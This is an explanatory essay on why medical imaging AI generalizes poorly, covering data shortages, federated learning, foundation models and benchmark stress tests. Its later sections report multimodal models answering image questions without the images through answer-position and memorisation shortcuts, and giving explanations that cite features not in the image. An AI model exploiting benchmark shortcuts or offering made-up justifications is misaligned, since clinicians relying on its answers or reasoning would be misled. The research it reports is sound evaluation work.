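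Algorithms often perform worse at new hospitals. AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?* reports on a review by Alice Yu, Bahram Mohajer and John Eng of 86 algorithms with external tests. More than 80% did worse on external data, and 24% substantially worse. Some did better, but Radiology Business' *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises* quotes a warning from Yu and colleagues that an external dataset may contain unusually clear cases or text that gives away the diagnosis. External tests are also rare. According to Radiology AI's *Exploring Model Generalizability*, one review found external datasets in only 83 of 6,018 papers.

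### COVID-19 models

The COVID-19 pandemic led many teams to build models quickly from whatever scans they could find. Michael Roberts and colleagues reviewed these models in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19* (2021). They found 2,212 studies from January to early October 2020, of which 62 passed their quality screening. They judged that none of the models in those 62 studies had potential clinical use.

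Many of the faults were in the data. Some teams took their COVID-19 films from adults and their comparison films from a public collection of young children with pneumonia, so a model can separate the groups by ribcage size. Other teams combined public collections that already contained each other's images, so the same film could end up in both the training and test sets. Drukker and colleagues recommend giving every image a globally unique identifier so that developers can trace such copies.

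Roberts and colleagues assessed published papers and did not run the models on new patients. Their review can show that the evidence for these models was inadequate, but a poorly tested model might still work. The review also covers only the first months of the pandemic, when scans were scarce and teams were in a hurry.

### Detecting race from scans

In *Reading Race* (2021), Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, including Lungren, trained standard image models to predict patients' self-reported race from scans alone. The preprint lists its authors alphabetically, and Judy Gichoya is the first author of the 2022 journal version.

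The researchers used three large chest X-ray collections, including CheXpert, the Stanford dataset that Lungren helped build. The models identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.95 to 0.99 on new films from the collection they were trained on, and 0.96 to 0.98 on the other two. Models for chest CT had an AUC of 0.96 on internal data and 0.87 and 0.90 on two outside datasets. Radiologists cannot see race in these images, and the team couldn't find a simple explanation for how the models did it. Predicting race from body mass index alone gave an AUC of at most 0.55, and predicting it from the patients' diseases gave at most 0.61. The AUC stayed at 0.94 or higher after the team removed information about bone density from the X-rays.

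The team then took a model that had learned to detect disease, froze the part that extracts features from the image, and trained only a new final layer to predict race, which it did with an AUC of 0.86. The disease model's features therefore carried information about race, although nobody had trained it to find any. This doesn't show that the model used that information to diagnose disease. Banerjee and colleagues are concerned that a model could misdiagnose Black patients in particular and that radiologists, looking at the same images, would have no way to notice. They write that this is the important issue, rather than the prediction of race itself.

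A developer can look for such errors by scoring the model separately on each group of patients, but this requires enough patients in each group. About 6% of CheXpert's patients were Black, compared with 44% in the collection from Emory University in Atlanta. *Reading Race* put 30% of CheXpert's 64,740 patients in the test set, which would include roughly 1,170 Black patients. If 2% of them had a particular disease, the developer would have only about 23 cases from which to estimate how often the model misses it.

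### How federated learning works

Hospitals could assemble more varied data by pooling their scans. *Clinical AI in Radiology* (2026) explains that US and European privacy laws allow this but require safeguards and formal approvals, and that many institutions are unable or unwilling to send their data elsewhere. Federated learning trains one model across several hospitals without gathering their images in one place. Segmed's *1,000 Citations and Counting* (2025) lists federated learning among the topics of the 2020 review.

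At Google, McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, developed the standard method for use on mobile phones. With hospitals in place of phones, it works like this:

1. A central server sends the same starting model to every hospital.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own images and labels.
3. Each hospital sends the new parameters back to the server and keeps the images.
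4. The server averages the parameters into one model and sends it out for another round.

Each hospital's parameters count in proportion to its number of cases. If hospital k has nₖ cases out of n in total and returns parameters wₖ, the new model is

w = Σ (nₖ / n) · wₖ

For hospital A with 8,000 cases and hospital B with 2,000, this becomes

w = 0.8 · w_A + 0.2 · w_B

If one parameter comes back as 0.60 from A and 0.20 from B, its new value is 0.52.

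This rule gives every case the same weight, whichever hospital holds it. If each hospital took a single training step on all its data before averaging, the result would equal one step on the pooled 10,000 cases. Hospitals usually take many steps per round to reduce communication, so the result only approximates training on the pooled data. The shared starting model is important. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two models for reading handwritten digits, the average performed poorly if the models had started from different random parameters, but better than either model if they had started from the same ones.

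The rule also lets the larger hospital dominate. If only B has a certain scanner, its scans have a fifth of the influence. The server could give both hospitals equal weight, but then each case at B would count four times as much as each case at A. Keeping the images at each hospital also doesn't guarantee privacy, since McMahan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may still be able to extract information from the updates.

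### Federated learning in real hospitals

In an encouraging early result, Sheller, Edwards and colleagues (2020) used federated learning to train a brain tumour model that reached 99% of the quality of one trained on centralized data. Mallinckrodt Institute of Radiology's *Federated Learning Could Have “A Catalytic Impact Towards Precision Medicine”* reports this figure from their paper, *Federated learning in medicine*. But making this comparison requires a team to pool the data as well, which federated learning is meant to avoid.

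A later project had to work with hospitals' private data and their own computers. In *Real-world federated learning in radiology* (2024), Bujotzek, Akünal and colleagues connected six German university hospitals. The paper appeared in print in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association* (JAMIA) in January 2025. The models outlined three kinds of abnormality on lung CTs. The team ranked them on four equally weighted measures, including the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between two outlines divided by their combined size, so 0 means no overlap and 1 a perfect match. The team also gave each hospital equal weight, regardless of its number of cases.

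Models trained at a single hospital did not generalize well to the others. In a test with three hospitals, the team left out each one in turn and trained a federated model at the other two. The federated model did better at the excluded hospital than the single-hospital models, with an average Dice score of 0.42. For hospitals that took part in training, combining the federated model's predictions with those of the hospital's own model worked best, with a score of 0.47 in the same group.

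These scores are low, partly because the team used a low-resolution version of the model and did no fine-tuning. A simpler method, averaging the predictions of separately trained models with no repeated exchange of parameters, beat the hospitals' own models. In one comparison it outranked a federated model, though that model had not trained on the test hospital's data.

Getting the system to run was a large part of the work. The hospitals needed contracts and an agreement that model parameters were not patient data. Nightly backups interrupted training, and computers at the faster hospitals sat idle while waiting for the slower ones.

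### Labelling and curation at every site

Google's method suited phones partly because people label the data by using their phones. If a model predicts the next word someone will type, the word they then type is the correct answer. A CT scan has no such built-in label, so every hospital in a federation has to label its own scans.

*Challenges in Implementing the Local Node Infrastructure* (2023) argues that federated learning reduces each contributor's curation effort, because each needs only a small dataset. Each hospital does have less to curate, but the total effort doesn't fall. The 10,000 cases at hospitals A and B still need labels, and now two teams have to apply the same definitions without seeing each other's images.

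Three of the six German hospitals outlined abnormalities by hand, while the other three corrected outlines that software had drawn. The corrected outlines contained more separate fragments, so the model was given different outlines for similar disease. Bujotzek and colleagues attribute poorer performance to these differences, which a more detailed specification could have prevented. They also found that adding hospitals could make the model worse.

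Researchers are trying to share some of the work. *Technical and legal aspects of federated learning in bioinformatics* (2025) describes a scheme for labelling skin lesions across sites while protecting privacy, and another for training mainly on unlabelled chest X-rays, but still lists inaccurate labels and differences between scanners as common challenges in medical imaging. Faults are also harder to find when the images don't leave the hospital. In the German project, some bad data passed the automatic checks and was discovered only because the model did worse at particular hospitals. People then had to inspect the scans by hand.

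## Whether data is still the main limit

Hospitals that train a model together still have to find, clean and label their own scans, so federated learning leaves much of the shortage in place. It is less clear that this shortage is what mainly holds imaging AI back. The abstract of *Preparing Medical Imaging Data for Machine Learning* gives an argument in four steps:

1. A useful model needs a large number of curated, representative images with expert labels.
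2. Most research groups and companies have only small samples from small areas, and preparing data is slow and expensive.
3. The resulting models therefore have limited use and generalize poorly.
4. The availability of suitable data is therefore among the chief obstacles to imaging AI.

The abstract says that the "chief obstacles" include data, so evidence that poor study design also holds the field back would not contradict it. The claim covers the availability, curation, representativeness and labelling of data, which makes it broader than a complaint about data quality.

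The least supported step in the argument is that scarce data leads to poor models. Careless testing or a badly chosen task could also produce a model of little use, so the argument needs evidence that the data caused the failures. The pneumonia experiment by Zech and colleagues provides some evidence, because changing the disease rates at the two training hospitals was enough to make a model generalize worse. But the experiment kept the number of patients the same, so it doesn't show that a larger dataset would have helped.

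### How many images are enough

Lungren had studied dataset size before the review came out. In *Assessment of Convolutional Neural Networks for Automated Classification of Chest Radiographs* (2018), Dunnmon, Yi and colleagues, with Lungren as last author, trained models to classify chest X-rays as normal or abnormal. The team had 216,431 films from 1998 to 2012, with labels that the attending radiologists had recorded prospectively. Expert radiologists labelled another 533 films by hand for the test.

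The table gives the AUC at three training sizes. Subtracting the AUC from 1 gives the share of normal-abnormal film pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order.

| Training films | AUC | Pairs ranked wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.84 | 16% |
| 20,000 | 0.95 | 5% |
| 200,000 | 0.96 | 4% |

The first tenfold increase removed about two-thirds of the ranking errors. The second added 180,000 films and made no statistically significant difference. Health Imaging's *Stanford researchers find more data isn't better when training AI* quotes the team's conclusion that useful models could come from "data sets of sizes already accessible to many institutions". This conclusion is in some tension with the review, which also lists Lungren as last author and describes most groups as short of data.

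The two are easier to reconcile if size is separated from representativeness. Many hospitals have 20,000 chest films, but each hospital's films come from one place. *Automated abnormality classification of chest radiographs using deep convolutional neural networks* notes that Dunnmon's team trained and tested on films from its own institution. An internal test can show that more films from Stanford add little at Stanford. The team asked for validation in other patient populations and found that the model did not reliably generalize beyond diseases of the chest.

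The task was also broad. Abnormal films are common in a hospital, so 20,000 films contain thousands of examples. If a particular disease appears on 1 film in 1,000, the same collection contains 20 examples, and 200,000 films contain 200. A plateau for "abnormal" is therefore weak evidence of how many films a developer needs for a rare disease. The test set was small too. If half of the 533 films were abnormal, an AUC of 0.95 would have a standard error of about 0.01, as large as the gain in question.

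Evidence from other tasks is mixed. RSNA's *Model Predicts Lung Nodule Risk with Fewer Data* describes work by Obreja and colleagues on 16,077 annotated nodules from the National Lung Screening Trial, with an external test on Danish screening data. As its title indicates, the model could manage with less training data. But a screening trial provides scans already collected to a protocol. AuntMinnie's *Big data or good data* covers a COVID-19 study in which Ran Zhang and colleagues varied their training samples from about 200 to about 2,500 patients. They concluded that data quality mattered much more than quantity for generalization. Both results count against collecting scans indiscriminately and support the review's demand for curation.

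More data did help with a harder task. *What Large-Scale Training Data Reveals About the Future of Radiology AI*, from the UCSF Center for Intelligent Imaging, describes a talk by engineers from the company Bunkerhill Health on models that write radiology reports and answer questions about images. Training on 1.27 million chest X-ray pairs raised the models' report-writing score above that of MAIRA-2, an existing model. The engineers projected that about 10 million chest X-rays could bring the error rate in question answering below 5%. That figure is an extrapolation by a company that develops such models, and only training on that many X-rays would show whether the improvement levels off first.

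In 2022, Gaël Varoquaux and Veronika Cheplygina instead blamed study design and evaluation for much of the field's slow progress. They and others later wrote *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI* (2025), which assesses whether claims to outperform earlier methods are valid. Chance alone can produce such claims. A model that is right on 90% of scans in the long run will usually score between 86% and 94% on a random test set of 200. A team that tries ten equally good designs on those 200 scans can pick the one that scores highest and report an improvement. More training scans would not prevent this mistake, but a larger test set would make it less likely.

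### Training without labels

Supervised learning dominated the field when the review was written. Many developers now begin with self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from patterns in the data without human labels. They use it to build foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks.

One method hides part of an image and trains the model to fill it in. Suppose the software divides a chest film into 196 squares and hides 147 of them. The model sees the other 49 and predicts the missing ones. If M is the set of hidden squares, xᵢ the true contents of square i and x̂ᵢ the prediction, the loss is

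(1/|M|) · Σ ‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖², summed over the squares in M

The hidden squares serve the same purpose as labels in supervised learning, and they cost nothing. To predict them well, the model has to learn how ribs continue and where the heart's edge normally lies. Muneer, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models in Biomedical Imaging*, write that such training helps models locate subtle findings. But the loss gives small findings very little weight. A nodule 10 millimetres across covers about one two-thousandth of a large chest film, so a model can reconstruct the film almost perfectly and still leave the nodule out.

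Another method uses the radiologist's report. The model turns each film into a list of numbers, u, and each report into another list, v, and training makes matching lists more similar than mismatched ones. With s as the measure of similarity, the loss for film i is

−log [ exp s(uᵢ, vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp s(uᵢ, vⱼ) ]

where the sum runs over all the reports in the batch. If there are three reports, and the film has a similarity of 2 with its own and 0 with the other two, the fraction is 0.79 and the loss is 0.24. If the film is equally similar to all three, the fraction is 0.33 and the loss is 1.10. Nobody has to label anything for this purpose, but a radiologist did write each report, and the findings that reports leave out are missing here too.

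Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist and co-author of the 2018 chest X-ray study, said in a 2026 webinar that developers can now train on much larger datasets because "we don't need labels", according to Healthcare Innovation's *How Foundation Models Could Transform Radiology AI*. If he is right, the review's requirement for expert labels is out of date, at least for the largest stage of training.

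Langlotz still considers data a problem. He said that privacy and the difficulty of combining data from different institutions have kept medicine from reaching the scale of general-purpose AI. Muneer and colleagues likewise call the scarcity of large, diverse and representative medical datasets a primary obstacle. Training without labels may even make access to data more important, because a method that can learn from any scan gives developers a reason to want all of them. Langlotz has a professional interest in pooling data, as a principal investigator at the Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center, which collects images from many sources for research. But Stanford's plans are consistent with his view. Its next model is to use about 1.8 petabytes of imaging data, equivalent to more than 11 million chest CTs of 157 megabytes each, which few other groups could assemble.

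Langlotz expected some results in time for the RSNA meeting in November 2026, and an open-source version for non-commercial research within 12 to 18 months. The plan shows how much data Stanford can gather, but researchers can learn how useful the data are only by testing the finished model.

Langlotz also says that the size of a dataset isn't all that matters. His colleagues reached the same accuracy with about a third of the data by using fewer near-identical examinations and giving more weight to unusual ones. This saves computing time but helps small hospitals less, because a team needs a large collection before it can choose the most informative third. Synthetic images also help, but they don't replace real scans. Training on synthetic images first and then on real ones worked best, while training on synthetic images alone was much worse than training on real ones.

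### Where labels are still needed

A foundation model turns a scan into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes its content. To detect a particular disease, a developer can leave the foundation model alone and train a small classifier on the embeddings:

probability of disease = σ(w · z + b)

Here z is the embedding, w and b are the values to learn, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. With an embedding of 1,024 numbers, the classifier has 1,025 adjustable values, whereas a conventional image model may have 8 million. It can therefore learn from fewer labelled scans, but it still needs some to learn which embeddings mean "pneumothorax".

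Microsoft's blog post *Medical imaging embeddings bake-off* (2025) describes a test of this approach with the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The test used 8,842 chest X-rays in seven categories, including normal films, rib fractures and three kinds of tube or line. A medical physicist and a radiologist jointly reviewed the cases. Training without labels improved the results obtained from the labelled films. Simple classifiers trained on embeddings from Rad-DINO, a self-supervised model trained on 882,775 chest X-rays, reached an average AUC of 0.907, compared with 0.872 for a conventional network trained on the labelled films alone.

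Microsoft's MedImageInsight scored highest, at 0.931, after training on 3.7 million medical images with accompanying text and labels. This doesn't prove that the labels made the difference, since MedImageInsight is also larger and was trained on more kinds of image. Microsoft was also testing its own product. Every film came from the same collection, so the comparison provides little evidence of performance at a new hospital.

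Human expertise has returned to training in other forms. Bunkerhill's engineers found that methods for ordinary photographs did not transfer to body CT. To make real progress, they had to add a structured list of diseases from experts and train the model to classify those diseases alongside its main task. At Stanford, more than 400 radiologists and trainees from 70 countries read over 50,000 chest X-rays, clicking on regions of the film and recording how they reached their conclusions. The project now has more than 100,000 of these reasoning traces, each of which takes more of an expert's time than a label such as "nodule present". Developers need fewer simple labels than they did in 2020, but some are now paying for more detailed ones.

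### Tests with the images removed

If models can learn from unlabelled scans and written reports, the harder problem may be finding out what they have learned. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) make this case in *The Illusion of Readiness*, which has 28 authors at Microsoft, including Lungren. They tested general-purpose models that accept both text and images, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

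Two of Gu and colleagues' benchmarks use questions from the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) and the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). Each question gives a short case description, one or more images and a choice of answers. The images include skin photographs and microscope slides as well as radiology. Gu and colleagues ran 1,141 JAMA questions and 743 NEJM questions with the images, then again without them. They also identified 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer from the text alone, on which random guessing would score 20%.

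The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | JAMA, with images | JAMA, without | NEJM, with images | NEJM, without | 175 image questions, with images | 175 image questions, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.6 | 82.9 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 66.3 | 37.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8 | 74.9 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 67.4 | 37.1 |
| o3 | 84.8 | 82.7 | 80.9 | 67.0 | 61.7 | 37.7 |
| o4-mini | 80.5 | 78.4 | 75.9 | 66.5 | 58.9 | 33.7 |
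| GPT-4o | 69.9 | 68.9 | 66.9 | 37.3 | 46.3 | 3.4 |

GPT-5 kept 96% of its JAMA score without seeing the images. Most of the questions can be answered from the text alone, so the score is not evidence of skill at reading images.

The 175 image questions are more revealing. GPT-5 answered 66 of them correctly without the images, when guessing would have produced about 35, and luck doesn't explain a gap that large. The questions may have been in its training data, since many are public, or it may have relied on which diagnoses are common and which tend to be correct in similar lists of options. GPT-4o scored below chance because it often refused to answer and the benchmark counts every refusal as a mistake, although a doctor should want a model to refuse when the scan is missing.

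These results are stronger evidence about the benchmarks than about the models. The prompt required each model to reply with only one of the options, so a model that didn't know the answer had to guess. The models also did much better with the images than without them, by nearly 29 percentage points for GPT-5, so they were using some information from the images.

### Changing the answers and the pictures

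The team also shuffled the order of the answer options in the 175 questions. Without images, this lowered GPT-5's score from 37.7% to 32.0%, which suggests that it had partly relied on the options' positions. With images, shuffling raised its score from 66.3% to 70.9%. The abstract's claim that models change their answers after trivial edits therefore applies mostly when the image is missing. Differences of this size could also be due to chance, since 5.7 points is only ten questions.

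Replacing the wrong options had a larger effect. When the team swapped all four for irrelevant answers from other questions, GPT-5's score without images fell to 20%, the rate expected from random guessing, so the original options had evidently been helping it guess. Its score with images rose to 90.9%. Wrong answers that don't fit the image are easy to rule out when the model has the image.

For another 40 questions, the team replaced the image with one that matched a wrong option, making that option the new right answer. GPT-5's score fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. Gu and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had learned to associate certain pictures with certain answers, but they acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to read. With only 40 questions and no doctors' scores on the altered versions, the test can't distinguish between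 the two explanations.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not help most of the models, and on two benchmarks it lowered the accuracy of all but o4-mini. The team read the explanations and found correct answers supported by features that were not in the image. A radiologist who relied on such an explanation to check the answer would be misled.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may score differently. Gu and colleagues found modest gains from one generation to the next, even under the stricter tests. Later work on text-only questions still found odd weaknesses. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026), only GPT-5, of four models, abandoned correct judgements after researchers introduced a contradiction, doing so in 5 of 40 cases. All four recognized urgent patients equally well.

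### Testing as a data problem

Poor testing and scarce data are overlapping explanations. According to the review's abstract, developers need curated data to "train, validate, and test" their algorithms, so the shortage it describes includes good test sets. Much of the work in *The Illusion of Readiness* was expert annotation. Clinicians had to agree on which questions required an image, and three of them rated each benchmark on ten scales, such as how closely a reader must look at the image. A test set also needs a reference standard, which self-supervised learning doesn't supply.

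A test set can be much smaller than a training set, which makes expert labeling more practical. If three radiologists each spend two minutes on a scan, 1,000 scans take 100 hours of their time, compared with 20,000 hours for 200,000 scans. The difficulty is choosing the right 1,000 and keeping them private, since a published test can end up in the next model's training data.

Some obstacles have little to do with the supply of images. In *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging*, Babu, Nehemiah and colleagues (2026) list two alongside the need for large, curated and labelled datasets: models that fail when scanners or patients change, and reasoning that doctors cannot inspect. They also report limited evidence from prospective studies, which follow a model's use on new patients. Finding out whether a radiologist will ignore a correct warning or accept a false one requires a study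 in a clinic, because an archive of old scans can't show it.

General-purpose models still trail medical imaging models on some radiology tasks. Gu and colleagues scored computer-written chest X-ray reports on how closely their findings and relationships matched those in radiologists' reports. GPT-5 scored 0.140 out of 1, and MedVERSA, a medical model, scored 0.273. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training data, but it gives little support to the idea that a large enough general model makes medical data unnecessary.

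### Lungren's later position

Lungren's public work in 2025 was less about preparing scans. In an April episode of Microsoft Research's *The AI Revolution in Medicine, Revisited*, he discussed generative AI that automates clinical notes and administrative tasks. *The Illusion of Readiness*, published that September, is closer to the subject of the review, but it has 28 authors, so its conclusions aren't Lungren's alone.

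The paper doesn't withdraw anything in the review, and both warn that a model that looks good in development can perform poorly in practice. The review attributes weak models to small, narrow and expensive datasets. But GPT-5 and competing models learned from far more data than any hospital owns, and they still used shortcuts. Gu and colleagues blame benchmarks that give credit for a right answer however the model reached it. They recommend documenting what each benchmark measures, reporting stress tests alongside accuracy, and using benchmarks to find faults instead of as targets. None of these recommendations involves more training data.
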